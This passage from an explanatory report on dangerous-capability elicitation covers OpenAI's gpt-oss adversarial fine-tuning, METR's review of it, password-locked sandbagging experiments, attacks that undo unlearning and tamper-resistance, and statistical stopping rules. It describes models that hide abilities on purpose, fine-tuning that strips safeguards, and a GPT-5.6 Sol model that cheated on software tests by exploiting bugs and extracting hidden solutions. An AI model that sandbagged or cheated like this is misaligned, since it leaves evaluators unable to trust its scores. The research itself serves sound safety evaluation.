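The seven-figure sum is the imagined attacker's budget, not OpenAI's spending. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many steps either model trained for, how many GPU-hours the runs took or what they cost. In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI lists cost estimates as a matter for follow-up.

The paper's description of the stopping rule is also incomplete. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used Cybench, but the paper does not report how often OpenAI tested the model, how small an improvement counted as none, or how long it waited without improvement before ending the run. For biology, the paper does not identify any held-out set used for stopping.

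Wallace and colleagues plot a learning curve for biology against the number of training steps. They report that scores improved substantially during the run but don't say whether the scores had levelled off by the end. The curve is for the test with long written answers, on which the model at first refused almost everything, so much of the rise reflects the model learning to comply. Even a clear plateau on this test would be poor evidence that the model had stopped improving at laboratory troubleshooting, the skill on which it fell furthest short of experts.

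*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* was in the 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The abstract for that version contains no new experiments or training totals. In the last sentence of the 2025 abstract, the authors wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR version, they instead write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from releasing it was limited.

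OpenAI gives several reasons why its fine-tuning may not have brought out the model's maximum capability. The training data was fairly small and left out important skills. For example, it covered code-breaking puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were basic, and other researchers have had better results with software that tracks progress and delegates parts of a task to other agents. Many harmful capabilities also depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and additional pre-training might supply knowledge that RL does not.

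OpenAI has some evidence that further pre-training on the biology data it removed from gpt-oss would not bring a quick gain. The company had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, but its o4-mini model, which had no such reduction, performed about the same on both general and biology tests. However, the two models may differ in other ways, and nobody reports having tried the extra pre-training on gpt-oss itself.

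The missing totals matter because the results have two possible explanations. More fine-tuning may have improved gpt-oss-120b very little, which would be reassuring about an attacker with $5 million. Or OpenAI's data and training may not have been enough to reach the model's full capability, in which case the results would be much weaker evidence about that attacker, who could collect more data and train for longer.

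### METR's review

Before release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to examine its method. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October. It had received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

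OpenAI accepted only recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, concerned either elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Reviewers could therefore ask for another dataset or a missing graph, but hardly for months of data collection. An attacker who has downloaded the weights has no such deadline. In their six urgent recommendations, the reviewers did not ask OpenAI to show that its training had levelled off.

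Some of the reviewers' recommendations changed the evaluation. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3, which was already close to OpenAI's High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology evaluations then in use. Much of the case for calling a model safe enough therefore depended on it doing poorly on this one test. OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, reran the models on a corrected version of the test, and created TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below experts. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying this would leave a major gap.

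METR had also asked OpenAI to state what compute, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have. OpenAI clarified these assumptions in the published paper, so the attacker's budget may be public partly because of outside review.

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table shows eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The table lists the other urgent one as partially addressed, which might explain the difference. According to the model card, which gives only combined figures for the three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent.

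The recommendation that OpenAI partially addressed was to set out clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High. OpenAI replied that it decides this holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure. The model card describes one expert score, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, as an indicative threshold, but an outsider still cannot work out what combination of scores would have stopped the release.

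The missing training totals are more serious because the full criteria for High are not public. If they were, a reader could at least see how far below the threshold the model finished and judge whether further training might close the gap.

METR also points out a route to harm that OpenAI's threat model excluded. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then use as a starting point. The attacker would benefit from the start-up's budget and expertise as well as their own.

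METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

### Later open-weight releases

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it had trained from gpt-oss to label content according to a written policy. The abstract of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) mentions baseline safety evaluations against the original models, but no new worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI had less reason to repeat that fine-tuning, since attackers already had the gpt-oss weights and a model trained to classify text was unlikely to be a much better starting point for it.

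*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a closer successor. It explains that the company adversarially fine-tuned versions of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models because refusals are not a lasting safeguard once the weights are public. The company also brought in outside testers, including the research group FAR.AI for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In every area, the testers found either that the models had no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, or that their safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

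OpenAI has not published what it spent on fine-tuning, so nobody can compare that figure with what Thinking Machines spent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, finds that developers differ greatly in their safety practices and that they have no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

Both companies compared their models with the open-weight models available at the time, but more capable open-weight models have since been released. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The model refused none of the evaluation's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks.

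Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High capability. A developer that repeated their exercise today with the same attacker budget could find that its model adds little to what is already available, yet still release a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss. To rule that out, it would also have to compare the fine-tuned model with a fixed threshold.

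## How many examples and steps experiments have needed

OpenAI has not said how many steps it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for, but researchers who study elicitation on smaller models publish their budgets, which range from one demonstration to more than a billion tokens. Much of that range comes from differences between the models before fine-tuning. A model may already have the tested ability but not show it, its developer may have tried to train the ability away, or the developer may have kept the relevant material out of the original training data so that the model never learnt it.

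To compare the experiments, we can express each result as a share of the missing performance:

share recovered = (score after training − score before) ÷ (full score − score before)

The full score is the model's score with its password, its score before its developer removed the ability, or the score of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

With an ordinary model, an evaluator doesn't know the full score and so cannot tell whether fine-tuning has reached it. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding abilities themselves. For programming, they took a strong model with 7 billion parameters and a weak one with 1 billion, and fine-tuned the strong model on a mixture of two kinds of example:

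- problem → the weak model's answer
- password + problem + password → a strong answer

Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one. After eight passes through the data, the model wrote good programs when it saw the password and imitated the weak model when it didn't. The researchers did the same for mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering academic and professional subjects. They then tried to restore the abilities without the password, using problems they had kept out of the locking data.

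On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

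Training on a single demonstration still took more than one step. With small sets, the researchers repeated the demonstrations until the model had seen between 256 and 1,024 in total, so a single demonstration could appear 1,024 times. They kept whichever number of repeats gave the best test score, which slightly inflates the results. A run took about an hour on one H100, or about $2 at the price assumed earlier. An evaluator who pays specialists for ten demonstrations and then trains on them only once or twice may waste most of the demonstrations' value.

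Adding more demonstrations often did not make up for their poor quality. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it outperformed Llama but often stayed far below its own full score, however many answers they added. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

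The source of the demonstrations also matters, even when their quality is high. On the code-mistakes task, training on reference explanations from GPT-4 left a large gap. Most of it closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model imitated when given the password. An evaluator looking for an unknown ability has no such model to supply demonstrations.

A small part of the recovery may come from further training itself rather than from the content of the demonstrations. On two of the four tasks, scores rose slightly even when the researchers trained the locked model on more of the weak model's answers.

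### Grading instead of demonstrating

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested what an evaluator can do with a reliable way to grade answers but no good demonstrations. Besides the 50 rounds of expert iteration described earlier, they ran 12 rounds of training the model to prefer the better of two of its own answers, which used about 26,000 attempts. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining code mistakes. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor model that it rarely produced a good solution to reinforce.

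Starting with SFT on a few demonstrations of mediocre quality often let RL reach high scores in fewer steps. The SFT had to be short, because training until the validation score peaked left a worse starting point for RL.

An RL run took about three GPU-hours, so compute again cost very little. But the evaluator needed tens of thousands of graded attempts to match the results of a few good demonstrations.

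### Whether one task unlocks another

An evaluator may have demonstrations for only some of the tasks that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, or one group of MMLU subjects, and tested them on the others. Scores were usually as high as after training on every area, and this broadly held even when each area had its own password. Training on programming also unlocked mathematics, and vice versa.

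Taylor and colleagues found a case where transfer between tasks fails. The two sandbagging models in their auditing game, Cedar and Oak, both came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Training Cedar on one answer to a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

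The results probably differ because some models underperformed on a wider range of tasks than others. Greenblatt's models and Cedar gave weak answers on almost all tasks, so training in one area could improve their answers in others. Oak gave weak answers only on hacking tasks. An evaluator who cannot get demonstrations of a dangerous task, and trains on a similar harmless one instead, would therefore miss the dangerous capability of a model like Oak.

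Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either of them. This training had worked on locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, which compared several elicitation techniques. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies used training data much closer to the test tasks. According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* also found that fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities that could not be brought out by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, a method that needs fewer resources.

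### One demonstration at 70 billion parameters

In the auditing game, the team looking for sandbagging could train on up to 16 demonstrations per task, written by a stronger Claude model. It used only one per task because it expected that more would also raise the scores of honest models. It trained on that demonstration many times and kept the version that scored best on the evaluation.

Cedar ended up scoring higher than it did with its password. On the hacking exercises, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so more than half of the gain came from something other than the ability Oak had been hiding. Choosing the best version on the test itself may explain some of the extra gain, and the demonstration may also have shown Oak better ways to use its tools. The demonstration result comes from a later analysis because the team ran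 out of time to try it during the game.

After one demonstration, most of the models, including honest ones, scored nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. This was the clearest example of a score that means little, because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstrated game.

Even with 80 person-hours and permission to train, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train on the evaluation task itself. This advice suits dangerous-capability evaluations because the evaluator mainly needs to know how high the score can go. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes SFT as the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities. It sets aside 400 MMLU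 questions for training and tuning, similar to the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed.

### Knowledge that a developer has trained away

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a model's knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and then tried to reverse the unlearning. They measured the results on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

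The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%. The most effective attack on the weights or internal activity then raised seven of these versions to between 57% and 71%, recovering 70% to 102% of what they had lost. The eighth, from a method called TAR, rose only from 28% to 36%. But TAR had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently, so its resistance had little practical value.

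Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning, on 128 examples or fewer, were enough to reverse the unlearning methods that left the model usable, though the paper's appendix also lists runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. On six of the eight models, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Reversing unlearning therefore took about as little training as unlocking a password-locked model, which suggests that these methods mostly hid the knowledge.

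The study also gives a reason to fine-tune models that outsiders can reach only through prompts. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private set of attacks from UK AISI on 60 of the 65. A few dozen training steps can thus give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out.

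### When the same attack gives different answers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, calls it the first method to be robust under the paper's demanding attacks, some of which ran for 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the shorter attacks, of 1,000 steps each, on the published model with the original code. They ran each attack five times and changed only the random seed.

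The developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts scored above 60% for each attack.

A second safeguard, RepNoise, did no better. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs at two of the tested settings produced a model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Switching to widely used training software, or slightly changing how update sizes varied during a run, also made attacks more reliable.

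The score before fine-tuning can also be wrong. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its written answers, the score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found similar instability. Across three seeds, RepNoise's harmfulness score ranged from 16 to 44 under one attack and from 10 to 46 under another. The study had originally used one seed, the only one on which RepNoise beat the rival method.

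A result such as "withstood 1,000 steps" depends on both the model and the attack used against it. A developer who relies on such a result should report the most successful of several attack runs and the settings tried.

### Knowledge that was never in the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that had never been trained on a subject would take longer to learn it through fine-tuning. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. The resulting model did about as well on general knowledge as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

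They then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 documents of the kind the filter had removed, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text soon disabled one of those safeguards but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

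O'Brien and colleagues write that the filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), treats the same 10,000 steps as the amount of training that recovers the lost performance. Both descriptions could be fair if the scores rose slowly throughout and came close to the unfiltered model's only near the end. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so it cannot show what a longer run would have done.

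O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a very large amount of fine-tuning, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in GPU time. The 305 million tokens are 0.06% of the number used in the original training, far below the 1% in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

Assembling the documents is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than getting the compute. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. An attacker who already has the right document may not need to train at all, since the filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An evaluation of a filtered model should therefore include a test with search tools or reference documents,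 whatever the fine-tuning budget.

### How the cost changes with size

Two studies have measured how much training it takes to reverse data filtering in models of different sizes, and they found opposite trends with size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining compute, to catch up with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, reversing the removal of whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, and reversing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as many.

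Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as a chatbot learns to predict words. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and their training data excluded proteins from viruses. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the excluded proteins until they predicted unseen viral proteins as well as models trained on unfiltered data did.

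The two smallest models had caught up with their unfiltered counterparts by the first check, after 500 steps. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 of GPU time, at 3 billion. A twentyfold increase in parameters therefore required at least thirty times the compute. Larger models learnt more from each step, but filtering had left them further behind.

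All of the models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of their original training tokens. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each size and type, so the exact trend is uncertain. They also stress that predicting viral proteins is not the same as being able to cause harm. Unlike the documents in *Deep Ignorance*, most of the relevant protein data is already public.

Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), fine-tuning on some of the missing sequences improved its predictions for others. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists, so nobody can measure what share of the lost performance fine-tuning recovered.

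Filtering does not always outlast unlearning. *DETER* (2026) measured how much medical text a model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, and a model that had undergone unlearning needed slightly more. A model trained with a third approach, which suppresses the subject during pretraining, needed 2.1 million. Medical text overlaps heavily with ordinary writing, so a filtered model may have had much less to relearn than one that had to learn specialised facts about pathogens. The breadth of the missing knowledge and the choice of test can evidently matter more than whether the developer used filtering or unlearning.

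### What carries over to frontier models

That a few good demonstrations can reveal a hidden ability seems to hold fairly well across model sizes. It held at 7 billion parameters in 2024 and at 70 billion in the auditing game. Mallen and Belrose also found that larger models needed fewer examples. If a frontier model were deliberately underperforming in a similarly simple way, revealing its ability would probably not take thousands of examples.

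The artificial locks are the weaker part of the evidence. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and when Le and colleagues adjusted the relevant internal signal, accuracy stayed low until the signal crossed a threshold. A real ability may be hard to bring out because it depends on several skills that the model rarely combines, and then there would be no single threshold to cross.

In a very small model of 18 million parameters, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking took two to four times as much data when they built the lock in from the start of training as when they added it afterwards. They warn that their results apply less to ordinary under-elicitation than to deliberate sandbagging, because the hidden ability in their models was unusually easy to bring out.

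Most of these experiments also used questions or short programs with clear right answers, while a dangerous task may take days and have no agreed solution. Demonstrations from another model can disrupt how a reasoning model works through a problem. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment is a reason for caution, since SFT on a stronger model's successful solutions added no more than four points.

We can roughly project the cost of teaching a model knowledge that it never learnt. Models recovered the missing knowledge, or the researchers' tests ended, at 0.06% of the original training tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and at up to 0.4% in the protein models. The same shares of gpt-oss-120b's training run, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour, come to about $2,300 and $19,000. Even if these estimates are ten times too low, a seven-figure budget would cover the compute. But they apply only to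 recalling facts and predicting sequences, and no experiment has shown that practical laboratory skill can be recovered as cheaply.

A frontier model may combine all three situations. Its developer may have filtered some biology out of the training data and trained the model to refuse, and the model may have other abilities that nobody has found the right prompt for. A handful of demonstrations would test for those abilities but could restore almost none of the filtered knowledge. An evaluator who doesn't know what the developer removed should also budget for thousands of training steps on relevant documents.

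The table summarizes the main results. The shares for unlearning come from the formula above. For the TAR reruns, the full score is the 70% that Che and colleagues measured for the original Llama 3 8B.

| Source | Model | Situation | Examples or steps | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | 7B, long answers | Hidden | 1 to 4 good demonstrations, repeated | Most |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | 7B, MMLU | Hidden | A few hundred correct answers | Most |
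| Greenblatt and colleagues | 7B, programming and code mistakes | Hidden | 26,000 to 32,000 graded attempts (RL) | Most |
| Taylor and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Hidden | 1 demonstration, repeated | More than 100% |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, seven methods | Trained away | 16 steps (up to 50 in the appendix) | 70–102% |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, TAR | Trained away | 16 steps (up to 50 in the appendix) | 19% |
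| Qi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, TAR | Trained away | 1,000 steps, best of five runs | At least 78% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B, biology | Never learnt | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Disputed |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3B, viral proteins | Never learnt | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | About 100% |
| *DETER* | 1B, medical text | Never learnt | About 100,000 tokens | 100% |

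## Rules for stopping

Most of the researchers in the previous section knew what score they were trying to recover. An evaluator with a new frontier model does not, and can judge only from the shape of the learning curve whether to pay for more training. A stopping rule is a condition that determines when to stop. Ideally, the evaluator writes it down before training starts, because a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that the curve has plateaued. If the developer chooses the rule after seeing the curve, it can usually find one that the curve satisfies.

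### Patience

Under a patience rule, the evaluator scores the model on held-out tasks at regular intervals and stops when the best score so far is no longer rising. If sₜ is the score at check t, the best score up to that point is bₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ), and the rule is:

stop at the first check t where bₜ − bₜ₋ₚ < d

The evaluator stops the run after p consecutive checks in which the score fails to rise at least d above its previous best. With p = 3 and d = 1 point, a run that scores 40, 46, 50, 52, 52, 51 and 52 stops at the seventh check, because the last three checks did not improve on the 52 reached at the fourth. OpenAI presumably used a rule of this kind for early stopping on Cybench, though it has not published its values for p and d.

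This rule measures the gain over a fixed amount of training, so it works poorly for learning curves that rise ever more slowly. Suppose a model gains 3 points every time the step count doubles, and the evaluator checks it every 500 steps. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds 3 points, but after 8,000 steps the next 3 points take another 8,000. With the same p and d, the rule ends this run at 7,500 steps because the last 1,500 added slightly less than 1 point. Continuing to 60,000 steps would have added another 9 points.

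### Gain per doubling

The evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring progress in doublings. If s(B) is the score after spending a budget B, the rule becomes:

stop when s(2B) − s(B) < g

Evaluators can derive the minimum gain, g, from the capability threshold and the assumed attacker. If the model is 10 points short of the threshold and the attacker could double the budget four more times, a steady gain of 2.5 points per doubling would reach the threshold, so g has to be lower than 2.5.

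The drawback of this rule is that each doubling takes as much training as everything before it, and the evaluator learns that a doubling brought no gain only after completing it. The rule also assumes that a flattened curve will stay flat, which is not always true.

### Crossing the threshold

Patience and gain per doubling don't take into account whether a score is above the capability threshold. An asymmetric rule stops training as soon as a score crosses the threshold, because that score is enough to answer the evaluator's question, while a lower score may not be. Otherwise, training continues until the budget cap or one of the other rules applies. Stopping early saves money on the most capable models, but evaluators don't learn how far above the threshold the model could go. The rule therefore doesn't suit a policy with a second, higher threshold that requires stronger safeguards.

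The rule fails if the score that crosses the threshold isn't genuine. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. If the threshold had been 100 hours, that choice alone would have decided whether the model crossed it.

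### How noise defeats these rules

A score near 50% on 100 tasks, as in the invented example, has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points if their errors are independent, so a gain of 2 points per doubling is too small to distinguish from noise.

Suppose an evaluator sets g at 1 point. If the model's true gain is 2 points per doubling, the rule will wrongly stop the run about 44% of the time. If the model has stopped improving, the rule will stop the run about 56% of the time, so it is only slightly better than chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator could need about 9,800 attempts per check, or 98 on each of the 100 tasks.

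A patience rule can end a run too soon if an early score is high by chance. Suppose a model whose true score is 50% happens to score 58% at the second check, and its true score then rises by 1 point per check. With p = 3 and d = 1, the run ends unless the model scores at least 59% at one of the next three checks. If the standard error is 5 points, the run ends about three times in four, even though the model was improving throughout.

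Noise also inflates the best score. If the true score stays at 50% for ten checks, the highest of the ten measurements will average nearly 58%. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in eleven open-weight models when choosing between prompts instead of saved versions. The highest score on the questions used to pick the best prompt averaged 1 to 3 points above their reference estimate, and 5 points above it in one setting. Part of that gap arises because the reference method chooses among prompts differently. Still, on law questions with prompts found by random search, the highest score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in only 15 of 44 cases.

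### The cost of looking repeatedly

The more often evaluators check a score, the more likely they are to see a striking result by chance. Medical statisticians worked this out for clinical trials, where researchers want to stop early if a treatment is clearly working. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when researchers analyse the data once. The rate rises to about 14% if they analyse the data five times as it accumulates and stop at the first significant result. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, it reaches 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000.

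These figures assume that each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2023) also give the worst case, in which every look is independent:

| Looks | False alarms, accumulating data | False alarms, independent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

Fine-tuning may be closer to the worst case for false alarms than a clinical trial is. Each check scores a new version of the model, so the evaluator can't simply add the earlier results to the latest ones. If every check also uses fresh tasks, the errors are independent. Reusing tasks carries some of the error over from one check to the next, which lowers the false-alarm rate but makes it harder to calculate.

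The standard remedy is to apply a stricter test at each look. For ten looks at accumulating data, a significance level of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The O'Brien–Fleming correction is very strict at first and relaxes towards the end, which suits an evaluator who uses early looks mainly to check whether something has gone wrong. Other methods let researchers change the number and timing of looks during a study, as long as the results so far don't influence when they look.

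Evaluators can also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval guarantees its coverage only when the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) also constructs intervals that allow continuous monitoring. Both methods apply to repeated testing of one unchanging model.

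### Which errors are harder to catch

A stopping rule can end training too soon and so understate the danger. This can happen because d or g is too large, because noise hid a gain, or because a lucky early score made later scores look like a plateau. An evaluation overstates the danger if it reports the best of many checks, accepts a threshold crossing without correcting for repeated checks, or counts cheating as success.

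An evaluator can usually check an overstated score easily, by testing the saved version of the model that produced it on fresh tasks. Finding out that a run ended too soon requires more training, which the stopping rule has just ruled out. So it makes sense to set d and g low, allow plenty of patience, and retest any version that crosses the threshold before accepting the result. This will sometimes waste compute on a model that has stopped improving, but that is a less serious mistake than stopping too soon.

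### METR's rules from 2024

METR published one of the few rules for ending elicitation as a whole, including work on prompts and tools as well as fine-tuning. METR's guidelines rely on the model's mistakes instead of the shape of a curve. Evaluators run the model on a set of development tasks, read the failed attempts, and sort the failures into three types:

- Spurious failures are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's ability. For example, the model refuses the task, or a bug in the surrounding software cuts off the instructions.
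- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix that might cause trouble on other tasks. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to errors elsewhere.

Evaluators can stop when they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. If new types keep emerging, they need only address the five most important causes. They then run the final test. If a spurious failure occurs during that test, they must correct it and rerun the task, repair the attempt and let it continue, or count the attempt as a success. Any remaining real failures count against the model.

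In 2024, METR tried part of this method on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It classified 45% of 152 failed attempts as real, 51% as spurious and 4% as trade-offs. It also sorted them into 17 kinds of mistake, and the five most common accounted for about 74% of the failures. An evaluator who stopped after those five could have left about a quarter of the failures unexamined. The two largest categories, bad reasoning and bad plans, are also hard to fix, so calling them "addressed" can only mean that somebody made a serious attempt to fix them.

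Counting every spurious failure as a success would probably overstate what the model can do. METR took ten failed attempts in which GPT-4o had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, and resampled its actions to remove that mistake. Four then succeeded, and three of the other six failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model often meets another obstacle once the first is removed. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that its guidelines can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly classify failures as spurious. They can also underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific mistake.

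METR's example protocol, designed for a small team with about a month, has a broader test for sufficient elicitation. Elicitation falls short if another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the final tasks. Under the guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, but they don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. That is reasonable for a team with a deadline, but an attacker with the weights could carry out such a search.

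If a developer's own team works for a month without much improvement, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But it cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress in AI agents may later make the improvement easy.

The protocol also requires evaluators to rerun all the tasks if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold after one attempt at each. They must keep doing so until the whole interval is below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. Checking the interval after every run raises the chance of wrongly concluding that the model is below the threshold. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, an uncorrected interval has a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below it on one check, and a roughly 7% chance of doing so at least once in five. METR therefore requires a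 correction for early stopping, but doesn't specify which.

The correction can change the decision. Suppose the threshold is 65%, there are 100 tasks, the evaluator planned three looks, and the model scores 58% every time. For simplicity, assume all attempts are independent. The Pocock correction, which is equally strict at every look, widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.289 standard errors on either side.

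| Attempts in total | Upper end, uncorrected | Upper end, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| 200 | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| 300 | 63.6% | 64.5% |

With the correction, the evaluator needs a third round instead of clearing the model after the second. Repeating the same tasks averages out only the variation between attempts, so the interval would still not account for any error from choosing unusually hard or easy tasks.

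METR called its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. Such an evaluation can also end without a firm answer. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

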